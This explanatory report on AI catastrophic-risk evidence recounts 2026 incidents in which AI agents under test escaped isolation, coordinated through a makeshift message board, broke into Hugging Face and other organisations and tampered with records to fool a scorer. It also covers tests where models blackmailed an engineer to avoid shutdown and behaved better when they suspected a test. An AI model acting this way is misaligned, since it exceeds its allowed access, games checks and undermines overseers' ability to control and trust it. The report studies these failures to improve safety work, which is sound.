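In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report the following month. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released, also took part.

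Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. They were supposed to work separately, but they had turned an internal service into a message board. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. Agents that worked on a task for longer were more likely to join in.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they found 1,200 agents using the board, 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents could already produce the answers by cheating, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that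 the agents gained nothing from the break-in, because the company's scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat. Some agents declined to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The known damage was therefore far below even California's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

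### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to recognise the problem before the break-in, and another when Hugging Face announced it.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Evaluations and training continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
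| 5 July | The overloaded service had failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it | Staff rebuilt the service, blocked the known weakness and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Staff began stopping the tests, and linked them to the break-in the next day |

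In early July, the responders treated the problem as an ordinary security fault and repaired it. But agents had reached the internet again by 8 July, because the repair did not address their tendency to look for a way out. OpenAI later found that this tendency had grown during training, where agents had sometimes earned rewards for similar behaviour.

Information also failed to reach the right people. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the message board was or why it mattered, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. OpenAI now promises clearer rules about when staff must report such behaviour and who can stop a test, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. The company had automated systems that check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version of this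 monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company improved the monitoring with this incident in mind, and a future incident may look different.

OpenAI's technical report concludes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its shorter public account uses "should have". METR and Redwood examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, so almost everything outsiders know about the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI. Official inquiries may reveal more. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company.

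OpenAI's promised changes include stronger isolation for risky tests, with several independent layers of protection, and monitoring of the written reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools in training or testing. The company also plans to reward models for stopping when a task is broken. After the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This rule responds most directly to the mistake of 27 June, when staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

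### Disclosures by other companies

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing contractor, Irregular, had left a connection open. Because the models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise, Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The operational failure explains only part of what happened, since one model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. The newest of the three models stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from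 three cases.

A month later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work had overlooked tests run by outside partners. It also reported that automated monitors had flagged some flawed training tasks, but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false alarms.

Meta disclosed a similar case in August. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it acknowledged that its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service and attributed the incident to a configuration error by Irregular. Two days after the disclosure, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to question how well Meta contained and monitored its models.

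Unlike most, Anthropic also published the number of test runs it had checked. The three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests. Those tests included only 122 attempts, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, and the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. The two figures count different things under different conditions, and neither measures how often AI systems misbehave in ordinary use.

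### What the incidents are evidence of

The incidents show that precursors to loss of control exist and that a leading developer can miss them. At OpenAI, agents acted against their developer's intentions, gained unauthorized access, worked together and tampered with records to deceive a scorer. The company did not know about the break-in for a week.

Other steps towards a catastrophe did not occur. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting power, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The agents often described their plans openly in their written reasoning. Staff were able to shut the agents down once they decided to, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model.

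These incidents give some support to each side in the dispute over learning from failure. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a repair that works on one failure to fail on the next, and the repair of 5 July lasted about three days. But OpenAI responded to the July break-in with much broader changes, and other companies found their own incidents because OpenAI had published its own. The incidents also fit well with Wildavsky's claim that safety and harm come from the same acts, since these companies were running the tests to find out how dangerous their models were.

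The errors met two of Goodin's conditions for trial and error, because they were small and people could correct them. But people did not recognise them at once. OpenAI took a week to discover its agents' break-in, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. These delays did limited damage, but similar delays could be disastrous with a system that was trying to become impossible to stop.

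None of this gives a rate of catastrophe. If there were ten such incidents a year and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of growing into a global catastrophe, the risk would be about 1% a year. If each had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, the risk would be about 1 in 100,000 a year. The incidents are consistent with both figures. Choosing between them would require a list of the remaining steps to catastrophe and a failure rate for each safeguard, which the NRC has for reactors. The failure rates would also have to be updated as models change, since a safeguard that reliably contains one model may not contain its successor.

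### What incident databases miss

Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database, for example, links its entry on the Hugging Face case to 12 reports and dates the incident to 11 July. The warnings in May and June became public only because the later break-in led to an investigation. If the agents had stopped at OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might never have heard of the warnings.

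Companies can also keep incidents quiet. Google learned in July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Willison quotes. The company said nothing publicly until the newspaper asked in September. Its reason was that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. But a record of near misses should include events that end without harm.

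Another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, with no sign that it had reached personal details (Mitchell, *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, 2026). The company took months to disclose the incident (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026), and later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Potential victims can also find incidents by searching their own records. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, did this and found that OpenAI agents had edited its sites without permission.

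Databases can also count the same incident more than once. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries, and it has two entries for the Meta case. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records no damage, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes changes to the other company's systems. Someone who counted entries would get two incidents of different severity.

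Duplicate reports are easy to remove from a count of near misses, but it is harder to correct for near misses that were never reported. A rising count could mean that AI systems are behaving worse, that companies are running more tests, or that more people are checking the records. The wave of disclosures in the summer of 2026 came partly from checking records, since several of the incidents had happened months earlier. To separate these explanations, researchers would need companies to report how many runs they searched, how thoroughly they searched them, and what they found.

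### Reporting rules in late 2026

Older industries collect incident reports directly instead of relying on the press. American nuclear plants must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a written report on a wide range of faults within 60 days, whether or not anyone was harmed. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. This gives people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed.

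The AI rules focus on harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face break-in apparently caused neither. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive an automatic scorer, so lawyers could argue about whether that provision applies.

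The European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. Under a voluntary code that accompanies the Act, providers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These rules could cover an event like the Hugging Face break-in, though it is less clear how they apply to a research model that a company never put on the European market.

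New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours once it takes effect in January 2027. From the same month, California must publish an annual summary of the incidents developers report to it, anonymised and combined. Researchers will then have a count of incidents that does not depend on the press, but it will leave out most near misses.

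## Experiments and tests on AI systems

In an experiment, researchers can choose the conditions, repeat the event and change one thing at a time, whereas investigators of a near miss have only the records it leaves. Researchers cannot experiment on a global catastrophe, so they test a part of one: an ability that a disaster would require, a tendency to behave dangerously, or a defence.

| What researchers test | Example | What an alarming result establishes | What a reassuring result leaves open |
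|---|---|---|---|
| An ability | Breaking into a company's network | The system can do it under the test conditions | Whether it could do it with more time, better tools or human help |
| A tendency | Blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown | The system does it in at least some situations | How it behaves in situations the testers didn't think of, or when it doesn't suspect a test |
| A defence | Refusing to help with an attack | Someone can get past the defence | Whether attackers will find a way that the testers missed |

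Alarming test results are easier to interpret than reassuring ones, because a single successful break-in proves that an AI system can break in, while a system that fails every attempt may still be capable of it.

### Moving an asteroid

Planetary defence comes closest to a full experiment. In September 2022, NASA's DART mission deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid 170 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Each orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes. NASA had decided in advance that a change of 73 seconds would count as a success, and the collision shortened the orbit by 33 minutes. According to NASA, debris flying off the asteroid roughly doubled the push from the spacecraft, and the pair's 770-day orbit around the Sun changed by 0.15 seconds.

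DART did not show that one spacecraft could deflect an asteroid large enough to threaten the whole world, since an asteroid a kilometre wide has about 200 times the volume of Dimorphos. But the same laws of motion apply to both, and an asteroid cannot change its behaviour because it is being tested, so engineers can use the DART measurements to work out what a larger mission would need.

The nearest equivalent for AI is a test of safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time, and 50 attempts about 99% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts for suspicious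 activity, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a large improvement in the refusal rate may give much less protection against a persistent attacker than against a single attempt.

### How many clean trials are enough

A test without any failures does not rule out a low failure rate. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n, the same rule that applies to years without a nuclear war. After 300 clean trials, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they need about three million clean trials. If a single trial fails, they need about 4.7 million trials in total.

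A failure rate of one in a million may not be low enough. The most widely used AI models answer billions of queries a day, so at that rate they would fail thousands of times a day. Most of these failures would do little harm, but if a single failure could cause a catastrophe, the rate would have to be far lower. The trials used to estimate the rate must also be independent and resemble real use. Running 100 questions 30,000 times each gives three million trials, but little evidence of how a model would answer other questions.

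Software engineers met this problem long before modern AI. Some safety-critical systems had to have a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour. This requirement led the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini to examine whether anyone could verify that a system met it, as they recalled in a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By the 3/n rule, verifying this would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 340 years.

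In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined whether software could be shown to be extremely reliable without impractically long testing. If someone knows nothing about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, they can give it only about a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. Engineers could extrapolate from the improvement in reliability as programmers remove faults, but a repair can introduce a new fault. They could run several different programs side by side, but the programs may fail from a common cause. Evidence of good engineering practice also helps, though nobody can say how much. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining all this evidence would support somewhat stronger claims, but nowhere near a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

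They concluded that nobody could demonstrate such reliability in advance for complex software. Some programs may still be that reliable, and a program that stays unchanged for decades can build up a record of reliable operation. AI developers release new models every few months, so each model has much less time to build up such a record.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Researchers can learn more from a test if they measure how close a model comes to failing. AI models generate text partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request on the first attempt might comply on the thousandth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic, calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's "elicitation probability". Every query in a test has such a probability, even if the model never misbehaves.

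Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues took the ten highest in a small sample, worked out how quickly the worst case rises with the number of queries, and extended the trend. They used extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Their method assumes that −log Q(n) falls by the same proportion whenever n grows tenfold, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds.

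Suppose that the most dangerous of 100 queries causes a failure one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous of 1,000 causes one one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will cause a failure about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. Testers who sent each of 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no failures.

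To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, some as small as 100 queries, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to the whole sample instead of its most dangerous part, underestimated it 72% of the time.

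Even a forecast that is off by a factor of ten could warn a developer about a failure that ordinary testing would miss. The forecast depends on the test queries coming from the same source as the queries in real use. Attackers who learn from each refusal would break that assumption, and so would customers who found a new use for the model. The researchers also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones covers six. The trend can only reveal a behaviour that already has some chance of appearing in the sample. If a model misbehaved only when it had a real opportunity to seize power, that behaviour might not appear in the sample at all.

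Later work has refined the approach more than it has relaxed these assumptions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to reliably forecast the worst case in the other 70%. This was a mild test of extrapolation, because the larger part was only about 2.3 times the size of the smaller and the set consisted of 309 questions in 25 wordings each. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the model so that a small sample gives a better forecast of its worst cases. It also warns that the alternative, deliberately provoking rare failures to count them, may itself do harm if the failures are severe.

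### Breaking into a simulated company

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest test of hacking ability so far. The target, called Zero Energy, was the simulated network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, this one had no weaknesses planted for models to find. AISI told each model to take control of the research systems and gave it no further help.

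Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of the test and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its 12 successes give 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 78% of the time under these conditions. Proving safety takes far more trials than proving an ability. Showing with the same confidence that a model behaves dangerously in fewer than one in a million runs would take about three million runs with no dangerous behavior, which would cost about $500 million at $168 each.

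AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the versions that the public uses. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network had automated protection but no defenders, human or AI, to respond to an attack. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In other ways the test could underestimate the models, since the larger budget or human guide available in a real attack might have helped them. The experiment shows that the models can compromise a well-protected network when no defenders respond, but not how often they would succeed against a company whose staff respond to attacks.

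GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's hardest test evidently did not mean it was harmless, since the model had taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Results also vary with the target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, the firm that ran the misconfigured tests for Anthropic and Meta, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38%), up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. From that score alone, one might not have expected its 11 successes out of 11 at AISI.

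Reassuring results also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, AISI reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network. In December, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a real laboratory whether AI models can make up for a lack of practical skill. In the summer of 2025, they randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, and the other could use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus.

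Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to measure AI's effect precisely. The results are consistent with AI reducing the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. At a success rate this low, a trial would need more than 600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate.

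At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got through. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

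The trial supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that practical know-how was a real obstacle, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. It also shows why written tests are a poor substitute for laboratory trials, since leading models already outperformed experts on many biology questions yet added little to what novices achieved in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices multiple-choice, written and programming tasks, which can measure how much AI improves their answers but not whether they could do the laboratory work.

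The result is more reassuring about the average novice than about the risk of catastrophe. A real attacker might have some training, more than eight weeks, or several skilled colleagues. A single successful group would be enough to cause an outbreak, so AI's effect on the most capable users could matter more than its average effect. Models have also improved a great deal since the trial, so a current estimate would require a new trial.

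### Whether good behaviour carries over

Another weakness of testing a model's tendencies is that developers can train the model to pass the test. In 2025, Anthropic placed AI models in fictional dilemmas where some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the same test. The newer models may have become less willing to blackmail people, or they may have learned only how to behave in scenarios of this kind.

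In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models to find out which explanation was right. Training on scenarios that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the advice had little in common with the test scenarios. This suggests that a model can learn something broader than the right answers to a test. A good score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the developer trained the model.

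Such success is not typical. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues gave two models identical alignment training, but the models adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A test that closely resembled the shared training might not have revealed this difference.

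Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems. There is no benchmark for a failure that nobody has noticed, and nobody can safely test what happens when a model goes from being too weak to take control to being strong enough, which is the change that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

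### When a model recognises a test

All these results are harder to interpret if a model can tell it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of test transcripts and records of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models may well be better at this.

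There is some evidence that models behave differently because they recognise a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to represent a situation as artificial, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on suspecting a test.

Even a small effect of this kind can make the 3/n rule misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in one real situation in 1,000 but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 99% of tests. It would then misbehave in one test in 100,000. Testers who ran 10,000 trials would have a 90% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If they saw none, they would conclude that the rate was below 3 in 10,000, but the rate in real use would be more than three times as high. More trials of the same kind would make them more confident, but the estimate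 would still not apply to real use.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. To judge how much of that improvement will last outside tests, researchers would need to know whether the newer model had also become better at recognising when it is being tested. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore putting more work into methods that examine a model's internal activity directly.

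Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as Claude models mostly did in the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed. A model that misbehaves only when it believes it is being tested can therefore still do real harm.

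## Models that break a catastrophe into steps

An experiment tests one part of a disaster, such as whether an AI model can break into a network. To work out how much the result matters, researchers also need to know how many people would try such an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage would follow. Probabilistic risk assessment splits a disaster into steps, gives each a probability and combines them. Carlsmith's six premises are a simple example. Nuclear engineers developed far more detailed versions, and several groups are now trying to adapt them to AI.

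### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event, such as the failure of a reactor's emergency cooling. The analyst asks what could cause the event, then what could cause each of those causes, until the causes are failures of parts with known failure rates. The causes may have to occur together, or one may be enough. In an invented example, the cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if their power supply fails. Each pump fails independently once in 100 attempts, so both fail once in 10,000. The power supply fails once in 1,000, so the cooling fails about 11 times in 10,000. The power supply causes ten of those 11 failures, so adding a third pump would barely reduce the risk.

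An event tree works forwards from a first failure, such as a leaking pipe in a nuclear reactor. The emergency cooling then either works or doesn't, and the building around the reactor either holds in the radioactive material or doesn't. The tree splits at each of these points, and the probability of each branch comes from fault trees. If a leak occurs once in 100 years of operation and the cooling fails about once in every 910 leaks, a leak without cooling should occur about once in 91,000 years.

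### The Reactor Safety Study

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, credit the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 with the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. His team modelled two real power stations in detail and applied the results to the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have. They estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or about one every 200 years across all 100 reactors. Minarick and Kukielka's precursor analysis later challenged this estimate. The team expected most core melts to kill few people or none. In their summary for the public, they estimated that an accident killing 1,000 people or more would happen about once in a million years, as unlikely as a meteorite strike that killed as many.

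The team thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated this uncertainty. The group criticised the thin data and the treatment of failures with a common cause, and could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. But it endorsed the method and recommended using it more widely. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

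The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened two months later. By then, American reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was only about 2%. The accident made a much higher rate more plausible, though a single partial meltdown cannot show that the estimate was wrong.

The accident at Three Mile Island supported the study's trees more than its estimate of the total risk. Safety rules had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident fitted that finding, since a valve stuck and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. However, the study had mostly considered operators failing to do something necessary, and had paid less attention to operators switching off a working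 system. Regulators relied on the method more after the accident. Models of this kind also produce the precursor scores for events such as the one at Davis-Besse.

### When safeguards fail together

In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables. The fire disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems, which were separate but had cables running through the same place.

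A small calculation shows how much such a common cause can matter. Suppose a disaster can happen only if four safeguards all fail, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 1 time in 10,000.

Now suppose that a shared condition, such as a fire or a flaw in software that all four safeguards use, is present 5% of the time and raises each failure rate to 60%. For the overall rate to remain 10%, each safeguard must fail about 7.4% of the time when the condition is absent. The chance that all four fail is then

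0.05 × 0.6⁴ + 0.95 × 0.074⁴ ≈ 0.0065

or about 65 in 10,000. The risk is 65 times as high, although every safeguard is exactly as reliable as before. Engineers who tested the safeguards one at a time would measure a 10% failure rate in both cases and would not notice the difference. They would have to test them together. Any two of the safeguards would fail at the same time in 2.3% of tests, compared with 1% if they were independent.

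The shared condition also changes which remedy works best. If the safeguards were independent, adding a fifth safeguard would cut the risk to a tenth of its current level. With the shared condition, adding a fifth safeguard that was also vulnerable to it would cut the risk only from 65 in 10,000 to 39 in 10,000, while making the condition half as common would cut it to 33 in 10,000.

In AI systems, a single cause can often affect several steps. A developer might use copies of one model to write code, review it and monitor the system that runs it, so a flaw in that model could affect all three. The steps of an attack can also be related. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so multiplying the chances of success at each step as if they were independent would underestimate the attacker's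 overall chance of success. They say that most current AI risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. Modellers make this assumption partly for a practical reason, which is that the number of pairs of factors that might be related grows quickly, from ten in a model with five factors to 45 in a model with ten.

### Three ways to adapt the method to AI

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues stayed closest to the nuclear tradition in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Their framework leads an assessor through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor then traces paths to harm in both directions, as an engineer would with the two kinds of tree. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote the formula that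 Wisakanto's team suggests for misuse:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying invented values of 50%, 10% and 2% gives one in 1,000. Wisakanto's team doesn't expect anyone to know such values exactly, so it uses broad bands of likelihood and severity, which the assessor combines in a ten-level table. This is sensible, because if each of the three values could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27.

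Murray and Barrett's own method comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. It begins with a specific scenario, defined by who attacks, whom they attack and how. Analysts estimate the yearly harm without AI, and then how access to an AI model of a given ability would change each factor in that estimate. Murray and colleagues intend the method for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but don't claim it works for diffuse harms that build up over time. It therefore leaves out most of the accumulative route that Kasirzadeh described.

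The third approach uses Bayesian networks to decide when a risk has become unacceptable. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which each event has a probability for every combination of its causes. In the example of the four safeguards, the shared condition would have an arrow to each safeguard. Evidence about one event can change the probabilities of others. If one safeguard fails, the probability that the shared condition is present rises from 5% to 30%, and the probability that a second safeguard will fail rises from 10% to 23%.

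Krystal Jackson and colleagues proposed a network of this kind for AI-enabled cyberattacks in early 2026. It is meant to estimate whether the risk has crossed a limit that would trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment, and it can include the effect of defences. But the number of probabilities grows quickly with the number of causes, and an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

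### From a test score to a ransomware bill

SaferAI has developed its method furthest. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, from fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Their most fully documented model covers ransomware attacks, in which criminal groups of about ten people break into the networks of companies with 75 to 250 employees, copy the companies' data, encrypt the originals and demand money.

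The first stage was to estimate the harm without AI. They assumed ten such groups, each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attack and about $0.8 million of damage per success:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at each step of an attack. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They estimated a 65% chance of spreading from the first computer to the rest of the network, 90% for gathering the data, 90% for controlling the malicious software from outside, and 80% for encrypting the data. Those four steps reduce the chance of success to 42%, and the remaining ones, including the initial break-in, bring it down to 6.4%. The damage consists of $650,000 in recovery costs and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and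 their average payment is $550,000.

This baseline can at least be compared with outside data. It implies that each group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. If everyone in the business earned at the same rate, the worldwide total would be about $600 million. The research firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024, so the estimate is plausible.

The second stage connects the risk to AI test scores. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that an AI model must find, exploit or repair. In October 2025, the best scores that Murray and colleagues used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and converted each score into the hardest task a model could complete. Estimators then judged what criminals could do with a model of that ability. BountyBench results informed the estimates for breaking in and for the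 number of groups, while Cybench results informed those for encryption and damage. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation drew 100,000 random combinations of values from the estimators' ranges.

The table gives the results for four of the factors. The estimates with AI came from copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five cybersecurity specialists. The first number is the most likely value, and the brackets contain the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

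| Factor | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves all the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 (3.7 to 58) | 18 (5.1 to 64) |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% (50% to 80%) | 70% (45% to 86%) | 71% (46% to 89%) |
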